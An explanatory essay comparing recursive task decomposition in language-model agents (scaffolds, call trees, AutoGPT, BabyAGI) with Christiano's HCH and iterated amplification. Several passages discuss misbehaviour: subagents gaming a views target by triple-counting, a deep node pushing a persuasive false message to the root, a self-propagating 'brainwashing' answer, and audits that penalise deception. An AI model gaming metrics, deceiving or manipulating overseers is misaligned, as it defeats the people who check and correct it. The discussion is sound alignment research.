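# Recursive Task Decomposition in Language-Model Agents, Compared with HCH

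## Model calls, scaffolds and call trees

In task decomposition, one run of a language model splits a task into parts, other runs do the parts, and one run combines their answers. The decomposition is recursive when a run that receives a part can split it again. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two experimental programs from 2023, popularised the idea by letting a model write its own list of steps and work through it. As of 2026, it is a common feature of agents, which are programs that let a model act on files, websites or other software over many runs.

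The same structure appears in an older thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it in 2016 to define what a person would conclude after far more thought than one person could manage. An agent that delegates parts of its task to copies of its own model produces the same kind of tree, so ten years of debate about whether HCH could be both capable and trustworthy may be relevant to software now in use. The comparison depends on how errors accumulate, what context is lost when each node reads only its own part, and where people can check the work.

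### Model calls and context windows

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as a machine for continuing text. A model call is one run of that machine, which takes one input text and produces one output text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) represents a model call as a learned function from a context c to an output y, where the context may also include images or video. The function has no memory, so a second call can use the first call's output only if a program copies it into the second input. Most of the software around models exists to do that copying well.

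Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the most text it can read and write in one call or one continuing session. OpenAI's specification page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's page for *Claude Opus 5* lists a window of 1 million tokens, also with 128,000 for output.

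Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as the text in its window grows, even while the text still fits. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes it as a gradual decline that affects every model, some more gently than others. The usual remedy for an overlong history is compaction, in which a program has the model summarise the history, then starts a new window with the summary in its place. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the new window holds the summary and the five files the agent opened most recently.

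### Tools, scaffolds and the agent loop

A model produces only text, so it can act on the world only through another program that reads the text and acts on it. A tool is a named action that such a program makes available to the model, such as reading a file, running code or searching the web. The model outputs the tool's name and the details of the action, the program carries it out, and the result goes into the input of the next call.

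That program is the scaffold, ordinary software that builds the model's inputs, runs its tools and controls when the model runs and stops. Many authors prefer the word "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes an attempt to keep both words, with "scaffold" for what exists before the model runs (the instructions, the tool descriptions, the register of available subagents) and "harness" for the software that then executes. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the software keeps rebuilding those materials as the work goes on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines the harness by its purpose, which is to give the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. I doubt that any scaffold meets that standard, but the definition explains why splitting tasks is part of a scaffold's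 job, since handing part of a task to a separate call is another way of choosing what each call reads.

An agent loop is a scaffold that calls a model, carries out the action it names, adds the result to the history and calls it again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one in six phases, numbered from zero:

0. Set the standing instructions and connect the tools.
1. Assemble the conversation so far into an input.
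2. Call the model.
3. Read the output. If it is a final answer, deliver it and stop. If it names a tool, go on.
4. Run the tool and add the result to the history.
5. Check the length of the history, compact it if it has passed a threshold, and return to phase 1.

According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, developers commonly cap the number of rounds. The loop can also pause at a human checkpoint, where a person can approve, correct or reject the work before it continues.

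The tool list in *Agents' Last Exam* includes the usual tools for files, shell commands and web search, along with tools that start, list, wait for and terminate other agents. The scaffold therefore starts another model instance through an ordinary tool call, and it needs no other mechanism to build a tree of instances.

### Call trees

A model instance is either a single call or a whole agent loop with its own history and context window. When one instance starts another to do part of its task, the new one is a subagent. The one that started it is an orchestrator, which divides the task, delegates the parts and joins the results. The call tree records which instance started which, with the instance that received the original task at the root. Its depth is the number of levels below the root, and its branching factor is the number of children per node. If every node above the bottom level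 has b children and the depth is d, the tree has b^d instances at the bottom and 1 + b + b² + … + b^d in all. With a branching factor of 10, a tree of depth one has 11 instances, a tree of depth two has 111, and a tree of depth three has 1,111.

The sketch shows three recurring shapes. A single arrow means that an instance passes its output on, and a double arrow means that it starts other instances and gets their answers back.

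```
Chain          A → B → C → D

Depth one      A ⇄ B, C, D

Recursive      A ⇄ B ⇄ E, F
                 ⇄ C
                 ⇄ D ⇄ G, H
```

In a chain, each instance works on the output of the one before it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a first call writes the outline of a document, the outline is checked against some criteria, and a later call writes the document. A chain can be read as a tree with a branching factor of one, although strictly the scaffold starts each call, rather than the previous instance. The calls inside an agent loop also form a chain, because each one reads the history that earlier calls left, but the whole loop counts as one node of the call tree.

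A tree of depth one has an orchestrator and a single layer of subagents that don't start subagents of their own. Sometimes the programmer fixes the subtasks in advance. In the orchestrator–workers design, the model chooses them after reading the task, which suits a change to a large program when nobody knows beforehand how many files need editing.

For the recursive shape, the clearest description comes from work on people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by a research organisation that looked for ways to combine many short pieces of human thinking, imagines a worker H who has fifteen minutes per task. In a chain of three, each H receives the question x, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer:

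f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

In the recursive version, each H can ask sub-questions of other instances of H, who can do the same. To compute 351 × 5,019, H might ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add the answers (1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019) to get 1,761,669. Such a tree could grow forever, so Ought gives it a budget of n calls. Each H allots part of her budget to a sub-question and loses only the calls that the sub-question uses. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. H's fifteen minutes limit how much one node can take in, much as a context window does for a model.

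Agent designers can also limit depth directly. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system with maximum depths from 0 to 3. At depth 0 the root makes no sub-calls, at depth 1 it can call plain models, and at depth 2 or more the instances it calls can make their own calls.

### Why divide a task

Dividing a task costs extra calls. Designers accept the cost for three benefits: fresh context for each part, parallel work, and smaller problems.

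A subagent starts with little in its window except its instructions, so the clutter of the wider task can't degrade its work. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens to explore a question and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a subagent reads 30,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the orchestrator's history grows by a twentieth as much as if it had read them itself, but it can't see what the summary leaves out.

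Parts of a task that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. If each call takes half a minute, 200 calls take 100 minutes one after another but half a minute in parallel. Running calls in parallel doesn't speed up a chain, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

Anthropic reports that on tasks with several considerations, models generally do better when a separate call handles each one. For example, one instance of a chatbot can answer the user while another screens the request for inappropriate content. This claim is based on the experience of people who build such systems, and Anthropic gives no measurements for it. Small parts of a task can also go to a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. Still, Anthropic advises developers to try the simplest design first, and considers one well-prepared call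 enough for many applications.

### A worked example: 200 contracts

Suppose a company wants to find conflicting clauses among 200 contracts of 5,000 tokens each, or 1 million tokens in total. That is too much for one call to GPT-6 Astra, which accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, and it would fill Claude Opus 5's window, leaving no room for instructions or an answer. An agent loop that used GPT-6 Astra to open the contracts one by one would run out of room before finishing the 185th, so the scaffold would have to compact the early contracts into a summary. The agent would then notice a conflict between contracts 3 and 190 only if the summary had kept the relevant clause from contract 3.

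An easier question to start with is which contracts expire before the end of 2027. Each contract contains its own answer, so the scaffold can make 200 calls at once, one per contract, and a few lines of ordinary code can collect the results. The call tree has depth one and a branching factor of 200. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so reading the contracts costs $10.

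Conflicts are harder to find because each one involves two contracts. One contract might give a supplier sole rights in Belgium, and another might give a distributor sole rights across the Benelux countries. Neither looks wrong by itself. Two hundred contracts make 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Checking each pair with a call that reads 10,000 tokens would take 199 million tokens and cost $1,990. Doubling the collection to 400 contracts would double the reading calls to 400 but raise the number of pairs to 79,800.

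The scaffold can cover the pairs more cheaply by splitting the contracts into 20 groups of 10 and making one call for every pair of groups. Each of the 19,900 pairs of contracts then appears together in at least one of the 190 calls. The costs below count only the contracts' tokens, at Astra's list price without discounts for repeated text.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens read | Input cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
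| Read each contract once | 200 | 1 million | $10 |
| Compare every pair of groups | 190 | 19 million | $190 |
| Compare every pair of contracts | 19,900 | 199 million | $1,990 |

Grouping moves the comparisons into the individual calls but does not remove them. Each of the 190 calls holds 20 contracts, so the model has to compare 190 pairs within one 100,000-token window, where context rot applies.

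In another plan, 200 subagents each list the clauses that might conflict with something, and one final call compares the lists. If each list is 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the length Anthropic gives for a subagent's summary, the lists total 200,000 to 400,000 tokens and fit in one window. The whole job takes 201 calls and costs about $38 at the upper end, counting the output tokens for the lists and OpenAI's double rate for long prompts. But the subagent with the Belgian contract has to choose what to list without seeing the other 199. If it writes "exclusive supply rights" and leaves out Belgium, the final call cannot find the conflict.

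A deeper tree doesn't avoid this. Suppose the root splits the contracts into two halves of 100, a subagent splits each half again, and so on down. Each subagent can find the conflicts within its own half, but the root must find those between the halves. That leaves the root 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs to compare, just over half of the total. One level down, the two subagents must compare another 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 pairs. The top three instances therefore make about three quarters of the comparisons, and each has only its children's reports to work from unless it reads the contracts again.

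Zhang and colleagues sorted their test tasks by how the work grows with the length of the input. Finding one planted phrase takes about the same work however long the text is. On OOLONG, a benchmark whose answers depend on nearly every line, the work grows in proportion to the length, and on their variant OOLONG-Pairs it grows with the square of the length. GPT-5, reading the whole input in a single call, scored 44.0 on OOLONG with inputs of 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with inputs of only 32,000 tokens. Both lengths were well inside its input limit of 272,000. The samples were small, at 50 and 20 questions, and GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so I wouldn't rely on the exact gap. But GPT-5 did much worse on the shorter inputs, which fits their hypothesis that the amount of text a model can use effectively depends on the task as well as on its input limit.

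## HCH, a tree of people consulting copies of themselves

People can also take in only so much. Seven years before AutoGPT appeared, alignment researchers were asking what a tree of people with this limit could achieve. Christiano posted his version of the idea on 29 January 2016, and it appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

### Christiano's definition

Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could use the same machine. The Hugh it imitates can therefore also consult the machine, and so on without limit. Christiano calls this recursive process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

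The definition fits in one equation. Write H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can put questions to a machine M. HCH is a machine M for which

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

M appears on both sides of the equation, so a solution is what mathematicians call a fixed point, meaning that putting M through the right-hand side gives M back. The equation doesn't specify who Hugh is or how long he has to think. Rafael Harth, commenting under the post, made both parameters, a person h and a thinking time t. In his version, a person's clock also has to stop while the copies below work on an answer, which is one of several reasons nobody could build it literally.

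Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Each node of the tree does only what a real person would do: read a question, think for a while, perhaps ask for help, and reply. An AI system that approximated the whole tree might be more capable than the person it copies and still reflect that person's judgment.

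HCH had practical appeal because developers can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but almost none of what a person does in ten years. Developers can also train a system on an easily measured substitute for a complicated goal, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warn in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that this can lead to poor performance or misaligned behaviour.

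A tree can produce a bad result at the root even if every node has good intentions. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal. A second group, who don't know what the views are for, reach the target by counting every view three times. Zhu also expects instructions to drift as they pass down, so that an assistant a hundred layers below the operator could have a badly distorted idea of what the operator wants. Christiano hoped to train assistants that check with whoever is above them when they are unsure, and that want to become more careful over time. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the plan if that property turned out to be fragile.

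### When the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked how the chain of copies stops. If the real Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy must do the same, and so must the copy's copy, but if he doesn't ask, the machine is useless.

A commenter named Vaniver replied that this happens with some strategies and not with others. A Hugh who forwards every question unchanged builds an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. A better Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the ones he can't. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, and ask a separate copy for each. The copy who gets the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas of its own, and the copy who gets the first of those may be able to prove it directly. Each copy then returns its proof to the copy that asked for it, or replies that it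 couldn't make progress.

Kennaway turned this into a rule that Hugh may ask only questions that are smaller than his own, in some well-ordered sense. Well-ordered means that any chain of ever smaller questions must end. The rule also ensures that exactly one machine satisfies the equation. Suppose every question has a size of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hugh answers questions of size 0 without consulting the machine, so he alone determines those answers. His answers to questions of size 1 depend only on answers to questions of size 0, so he determines those as well, and the same reasoning applies to every larger size.

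The size need not measure the question's difficulty. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could attach a number recording how finely he has already divided a question, and the budget of calls in Ought's version serves a similar purpose. If the message includes "three levels left", the question eventually reaches a copy with no levels left, who has to answer or give up, even if each Hugh passes it on unchanged.

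Without such a rule, the equation can have many solutions or none. Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. The equation then reads M(q) = M(q), and "yes" and "no" both satisfy it. If he instead gives the opposite of its reply, neither answer satisfies the equation. The same problems arise when question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

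Some of the extra solutions are unpleasant. The commenter cousin_it described a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique when the questions don't get smaller. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't rely on a training method to find a good one by itself.

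### Versions that someone could build

Since nobody has a perfect imitator of Hugh, Christiano defined variants that replace it with something that exists. Let P be a prediction algorithm, such as a trained language model. HCH^P is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH^P. P predicts one person at a time, and that person's help consists of P's other predictions. P's prediction of HCH, by contrast, is a single guess about what the perfect tree would say. Christiano expected HCH^P to make worse predictions but to be easier to build. It is easier partly because researchers can let a real person consult HCH^P, record what they say and train P on it, whereas they can't observe the perfect tree.

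The second variant, max-HCH^A, uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, which learns by trying to earn a high score from a person who consults max-HCH^A before judging A's output. Unlike HCH^P, which reproduces what a person would say, max-HCH^A can produce an answer no person would have thought of, as long as a person with this help would rate it highly. Christiano also mentioned a version in which a betting market makes the predictions.

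By definition, none of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH^A could probably match the learner it uses, but that HCH^P and the market version probably couldn't match the predictor and the market they use. He also saw a tension between capability and faithfulness. A person who refuses suspicious help and rejects answers they can't follow gets less out of the tree but keeps more control over its conclusions. In 2016 he left open whether a prudent person could have both.

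### Iterated amplification

Running HCH^P as a literal tree takes one prediction per node, so the cost grows with the number of nodes. Iterated amplification trains a model to give, in one call, the answer that a tree would have given. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic operation, Amp(M), as a person answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, imitative amplification, the loop runs as follows:

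1. Train a model M0 to answer questions as the person answers them alone.
2. Amplify it. Give the person a new question and let them put sub-questions to M0, then combine the replies into an answer. The person and M0 together are Amp(M0).
3. Distil the result. Train a new model, M1, to give Amp(M0)'s answer directly, with no person and no sub-questions.
4. Return to step 2 with M1 in place of M0, and repeat.

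The training signal for hard questions comes from combined answers to easier ones, so the method uses no outside reward. Christiano and colleagues tried it on algorithmic tasks and reported that it learned complex behaviour efficiently. A model can also replace the person in step 2 some of the time.

If every round of training were perfect and the person always asked ten sub-questions, the models would correspond to these trees:

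| Model | What it imitates | People in the equivalent tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M0 | The person alone | 1 |
| M1 | The person helped by M0 | 11 |
| M2 | The person helped by M1 | 111 |
| M3 | The person helped by M2 | 1,111 |
| M9 | The person helped by M8 | 1,111,111,111 |

The person never does the work of the whole tree. If each round needs 1,000 training answers and each answer takes the person a day, reaching M9 takes ten rounds, counting the first, or 10,000 person-days. The tree that M9 imitates contains more than a billion person-days of work.

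Training is imperfect in practice, and Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The new model is stronger than the one it replaces but much weaker than the person-and-model team that taught it. Christiano's plan relied on that gap for safety, because the stronger team can examine the new model's reasons for its actions. The team audits at random, since thorough audits take a lot of work, and penalises deception so heavily that the model has nothing to gain from it. In the 2020 overview's scheme, Amp(M) likewise oversees M at intervals during training. Zhu calls it a common misconception that imitation alone keeps the system aligned, and says alignment depends mostly on these extra checks.

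In HCH, every question and reply is text that somebody could read, whereas a distilled model answers without writing out the sub-questions. Zhu stresses that no agent the loop produces thinks like an HCH. The loop most resembles HCH during step 2, when the person divides a task among copies of the current model, one level deep. According to Zhu, getting a trained model to explain its own thinking comprehensibly was a major open problem and the part of the plan that Christiano was working on most.

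### Ten levels, ten questions, one day

Without limits on time or copies, HCH is hard to reason about, so cousin_it proposed a budget. Each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions of the next level, and there are ten levels in total. With the root as level one, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people,

and the same number of person-days, or about 3 million years of thought. Nine in ten of those people sit at the bottom and can't ask anyone anything. If everyone sends out their ten questions together, the answer could still arrive in ten days, since only one day per level has to happen in sequence.

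cousin_it asked what the hardest problem was that this tree could solve. Christiano said that it depended on the person, and that he thought it was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass one another pointers (short labels for stored material). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

cousin_it didn't find this obvious, because a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Could Christiano describe how the people at each level would typically spend their days? The exchange ends there.

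Nobody in the tree learns for more than a day, so all progress has to consist of text that a newcomer can use within a day. A student who spends a year on calculus gains skill, much of which never gets written down. Despite its 3 million years of labour, the tree has no experienced mathematicians unless Hugh was already one.

Zhu gives an argument for optimism that tries to get around this by trading time for talent. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. He then supposes that someone with an IQ of 160 could match one year of that person's progress in 100 years, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. The person with an IQ of 120 would then need

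2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

The ten-level tree has less than a five-hundredth of that, but three more levels would bring it to about 3 billion person-years. Each ratio is a guess, though, and the argument is about one person who remembers what they learned a century earlier, whereas people in the tree start afresh every day.

### Strong HCH

In Vaniver's example, copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it, because messages mostly travel up and down the tree. The basic version, usually called weak HCH, also limits the size of a problem. If the root has only fifteen minutes, it can't read a list of a million items, so the tree can't begin to sort it.

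Pointers remove the second restriction. A node can open a pointer to see the stored text, or pass the pointer unopened to another node. Ought uses the example of a book stored as a linked list, where the reader gets the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. In the contract search, the subagent that reported "exclusive supply rights" and left out Belgium could attach a pointer to the clause itself. The node above could then find the missing word if it opened the pointer.

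In weak HCH, a copy disappears once it has answered. Strong HCH lets nodes keep and share pointers to other nodes, so a person can return to a copy with a follow-up question or let a third copy consult it. Ought treats a copy as a record with versions. A message to @1 produces a reply and a new version, @2, and both versions can receive further messages. Real people can't go back to an earlier state of mind, so in an experiment a new worker would have to pick up from the notes in that version's workspace. Ought attributes the idea of pointers to data to a separate proposal by Christiano, and the idea of pointers to agents to strong HCH. Zhu describes strong HCH more loosely, as nodes that talk to one another directly and share an external memory. Zhu also notes that by 2018 Christiano meant the strong version when he wrote "HCH", although most other people still meant the weak one.

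Weak and strong HCH differ in which problems they can solve. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* considers an idealised Hugh who can do any calculation that takes time polynomial in the length of the question. Weak HCH lets him solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input, while strong HCH lets him solve every problem in R, the class of problems a computer can solve in finite time.

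The proof for the weak case shows how a tree of simple steps can, in principle, carry out a very long computation. Hugh wants to know whether the computation ends in "accept" or "reject", so he asks what state the machine is in at the last step, number i. The copy who receives this question asks three questions about step i − 1: the machine's state together with the symbol it was reading, the symbol to the left and the symbol to the right. The copy then uses the answers and a small table of rules to work out step i. Each question concerns an earlier step than its parent, and a copy asked about step 0 reads off the starting position. The questions stay short because even in a computation of 2^100 steps, a 31-digit number is enough to name any step. For problems beyond EXP, the step numbers can grow too long to write in a question of polynomial length, and pointers help with this.

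The tree in that proof would be 2^100 levels deep and every copy would have to be flawless, so the result gives an upper limit on what the structure could do but can't be used to predict what people with a day each would achieve. Strong HCH also has a drawback that the classification doesn't capture. If Hugh can return to the same sub-tree as often as he likes, and it is already more capable than he is, his best option may be to keep asking it his original question. It's then unclear what he adds by managing it.

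### Factored cognition, and two early tests

Everything above assumes that hard thinking can be divided into pieces. Ought's *Progress update* (July 2018) calls this line of work factored cognition, and says it explores whether people who don't know the big picture can answer a difficult question together by each working on a small piece of it. The factored cognition hypothesis is that they can. The hypothesis is about capability, and whether the assembled system would still pursue the person's goals is a separate question. The two are connected, though, because a safe system that is much weaker than its rivals may not get much use.

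Choosing a house is easier to divide among copies than finding conflicts between contracts. With 100 cities, 20 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features to check, a tree could give each of 40,000 copies one feature of one neighbourhood. Another 2,000 copies could each judge a neighbourhood from its 20 reports, and 1,999 pairwise comparisons would pick a winner. This works because a copy can judge the price per square metre without knowing about the schools.

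Ought built software to test the hypothesis on people. Its app Mosaic enforced a tree structure in which each user saw only one sub-question. According to Ought's December 2018 *Progress update*, a smaller project called Relay was meant to show how people would divide work when they weren't forced to use recursive questions and answers.

Relay ran from September to November 2018. A programmer had ten minutes to work on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, using a shared code editor and notes document. The next programmer, who had seen none of the work, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the right answer. The problems would have taken one of the players between 20 and 90 minutes alone. Of the 103 programmers who volunteered, a smaller group did much of the work. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five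 people. After 48 hours of combined work, they had solved four.

Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, an average of about 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range a solo player would have needed. But the turns weren't spread evenly, the players were new to working in relays, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. It concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than solo players on these problems.

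On a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 people took turns, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because ten-minute turns were too short to understand the program and find the fault. One participant described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes used the whole turn reading. The same participant felt most useful when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the wider problem. Players also started labelling their notes to show others which parts to skip. The relay went well when someone had already divided the problem into parts, which required understanding it first.

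Relay was a chain with one set of notes and no copies answering sub-questions in parallel, so it tested only part of what HCH needs. It tested whether newcomers can make progress in short turns, and the result was discouraging but hardly decisive. Ought's defenders said they never expected a handful of people to solve hard problems this way without larger trees or some automation.

OpenAI tried a tree of model calls in 2021, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* by Jeff Wu and colleagues, including Christiano. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The method divided a book into sections, and the model summarised each one, then summarised the summaries until only one remained. The researchers trained the model on summaries written by human labellers and on the labellers' comparisons of alternative summaries. The labellers could judge the model's work quickly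 without having read the whole book, so their judgements were an early form of human checkpoint, applied during training. The best summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

That result supports a narrower version of the hypothesis than HCH requires. Every node in the summary tree did the same task and the tree's shape was fixed in advance, so no node had to work out which questions to ask, which the relay players had struggled to do. Christiano remained interested in the general approach, and in 2023 he argued that agents like AutoGPT, which work through readable steps, could be good for safety.

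### The bureaucracy objection

Zhu describes a corporation as teams of teams of people doing mental work, and concludes that weak HCH could reproduce the output of any corporation. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison is a good one, but he expects HCH to fail in the same ways as bureaucracies and for the same reasons.

Wentworth points out that organisations with HCH's purpose already exist, such as government intelligence agencies, which gather information from many people to support a decision-maker at the top. In his experience, these agencies are no less dysfunctional than other large organisations, though most of the people in them mean well. He attributes the dysfunction to a shortage of good interfaces, which are ways to split a problem so that people can work on the parts separately. People are bad at finding new interfaces, and he argues that anyone with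 a reliable method for finding them at scale could make a great deal of money.

Wentworth also argues that someone who knows too little about a field to tell an expert from a prestigious fraud probably also knows too little to tell who could make that distinction for them. Asking a copy doesn't help, since the copy knows no more. Copies can't correct the first question either, because the root's English wording only roughly captures what they want, and no one lower down can compare the wording with the intention. Wentworth says this happens constantly in software companies, where a boss can explain the whole problem without dividing it and the engineers still build the wrong thing.

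The most obvious reply is that employees compete for pay and credit, while copies of one person have the same values. Wei Dai argued that in economic theories of the firm, most inefficiency comes from differing interests, so their lessons might not apply to HCH. Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH overall, but thought Wentworth was too confident that evidence from real organisations settled the matter.

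Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side. He argued that prices carry information even among people with a common goal. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do, until they switched to charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a person brought home. They trusted one another to report honestly, but the charge still prevented a lot of argument because nobody had known how much a given restriction burdened the others.

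Wentworth also argued that shared values don't stop bad ideas from spreading. A copy far down the tree might ignore its task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a persuasive argument attached. If the argument is persuasive enough, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true. In an enormous tree this would happen many times, and the messages most likely to be passed on would be the ones that reached the root. A commenter suggested that regular experiments would help filter out bad ideas by letting the copies check claims against something besides one another.

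A more substantial defence is that HCH doesn't need to be efficient. Unlike a company, an unbounded tree can spend 99% of its effort checking its own work. The person at the root could send the whole question to many separate teams, have other teams criticise the results, and ask at every level whether anyone had misunderstood, much as a scientific community does. Voting among separate attempts is a simple form of this. Pointers would also let a copy look up the context of its own question. On this view, the bureaucracy objection shows that HCH would be wasteful, but gives no strong reason to expect a confident wrong answer rather than an honest admission of failure.

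Wentworth responded that somebody still has to decide what the 99% should do. He argued that if the defence against every problem is that the people in the tree can handle it, the scheme depends on a long unwritten list of things those people must get right, and he wanted that list in advance. The defender agreed that there was an unwritten list and said this was the reason for putting people in the tree.

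They roughly agreed on where they differed. The defender was fairly confident that a hand-picked team, given a couple of weeks and access to their own HCH, would find the questions that needed asking. Wentworth thought that watching the tree at work could never confirm this, because an observer who doesn't know the right questions can't tell that one is missing. He accepted that the same problem applies to a person thinking alone, but said that nothing better is available in that case.

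The defence is weaker for any system with a limited budget, as the defender conceded about iterated amplification. Most of the safeguards they had in mind for HCH were elaborate, and a training process wouldn't have the resources to set up anything similar on the same scale. The problem is worse for an agent whose every call costs money. If 99% of the calls in the contract example were checks, reading 200 contracts would cost $1,000 instead of $10.

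## Single loops and planner–executor designs

Wentworth meant the comparison with a bureaucracy as a criticism, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) used the same word for something he expected AI developers to build. In *What 2026 looks like*, he predicted that by 2025 they would care less about making models bigger than about running them longer in "bureaucracies of various designs" before the models answered. In an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said the idea was basically what people now call agent frameworks. He attributed the accuracy of his dates partly to luck and said he had wrongly expected developers to train agents on games.

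AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the programs that first made the idea popular in spring 2023, each called a model repeatedly in a loop and had little in common with a bureaucracy. They differed mainly in where they kept the plan.

### AutoGPT: one command at a time

Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which he then spelled Auto-GPT, under the name Significant Gravitas. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* describes an experiment that chains together a model's "thoughts" to pursue whatever goal the user sets. It soon had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, according to an early guide by Maarten Grootendorst, who breaks the program down into a short cycle. With the details of the prompt filled in, a run goes like this:

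1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and a few goals, such as "write a short story about flowers". The scaffold copies them into a fixed prompt that also lists 20 commands, from searching Google and writing files to sending a tweet and doing nothing.
2. The scaffold adds stored memories, recent messages and a closing instruction to choose the next command.
3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format. The first part holds its thoughts, including its reasoning, a short bulleted plan and some criticism of its own work. The second part holds exactly one command, with the details needed to run it.
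4. The scaffold runs the command, once the user of *Auto-GPT* has typed "y" to approve it.
5. The scaffold turns the input and output of this round into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and saves them.
6. The cycle returns to step 2 with a new call.

Only the command affects the world. The plan is text inside the reply, and the program keeps no list of the plan's steps, so it can't track which ones are done. If the plan in round 12 leaves out something from the plan in round 3, the software can't detect the omission. On the next call, the model writes another plan based on whatever its input contains.

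That input was small. The prompt stated that the model's short-term memory held about 4,000 words and told it to save important information to files at once. A long run produces far more text than that, so AutoGPT searched its stored embeddings for relevant material instead of passing on the whole history. In *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, a copy of the file that builds the input, the program uses the last nine messages as its search query and retrieves ten memories, then discards them one at a time until the input is down to 2,500 tokens. An early decision therefore returns to the input only if it is similar enough to the latest messages and there is room for it. A decision about the story's narrator might not resurface while the agent is trying to fix a problem with a file name.

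### Where AutoGPT could branch

Four of the 20 commands let the model start a helper agent with a name, a task and a prompt, send it further messages, list the existing helpers and delete them. According to the prompt, the helpers ran on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, and were suited to simple tasks.

AutoGPT's main loop could add a branch to its call tree by starting a helper, a second model instance with its own prompt. The helper's reply went back to the main loop, which could then send it another message, a little like a person in strong HCH who asks an earlier copy a follow-up question. But the helper was a weaker model than the one that delegated to it, and it depended on the main loop to explain the task properly. At each step the model chose between using a helper and running other commands, and a run in which it never used a helper remained a chain.

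### BabyAGI: three prompts and a list

BabyAGI kept its plan outside the model, in a list that the program maintained. Its creator, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, posted the original on Twitter on 28 March 2023, then released a pared-down version, *babyagi*, with 140 lines, 105 of them code. Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI spread partly because it was simpler than AutoGPT and partly because of its whimsical name.

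The program takes the first task from the list, has the model do it, and stores the result. It has the model propose new tasks, then put the list in order, and starts again. Each round needs three model calls, each with its own prompt. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, prints all three prompts and the code that connects them.

| Prompt | What the model reads | What it returns |
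| --- | --- | --- |
| Execute | The objective, the current task, the names of up to five finished tasks | A result, in prose |
| Create tasks | The objective, the latest result, the task that led to it, the unfinished tasks | New tasks that shouldn't overlap with the unfinished ones |
| Reorder | The objective and all unfinished tasks | The same tasks, renumbered in order of priority |

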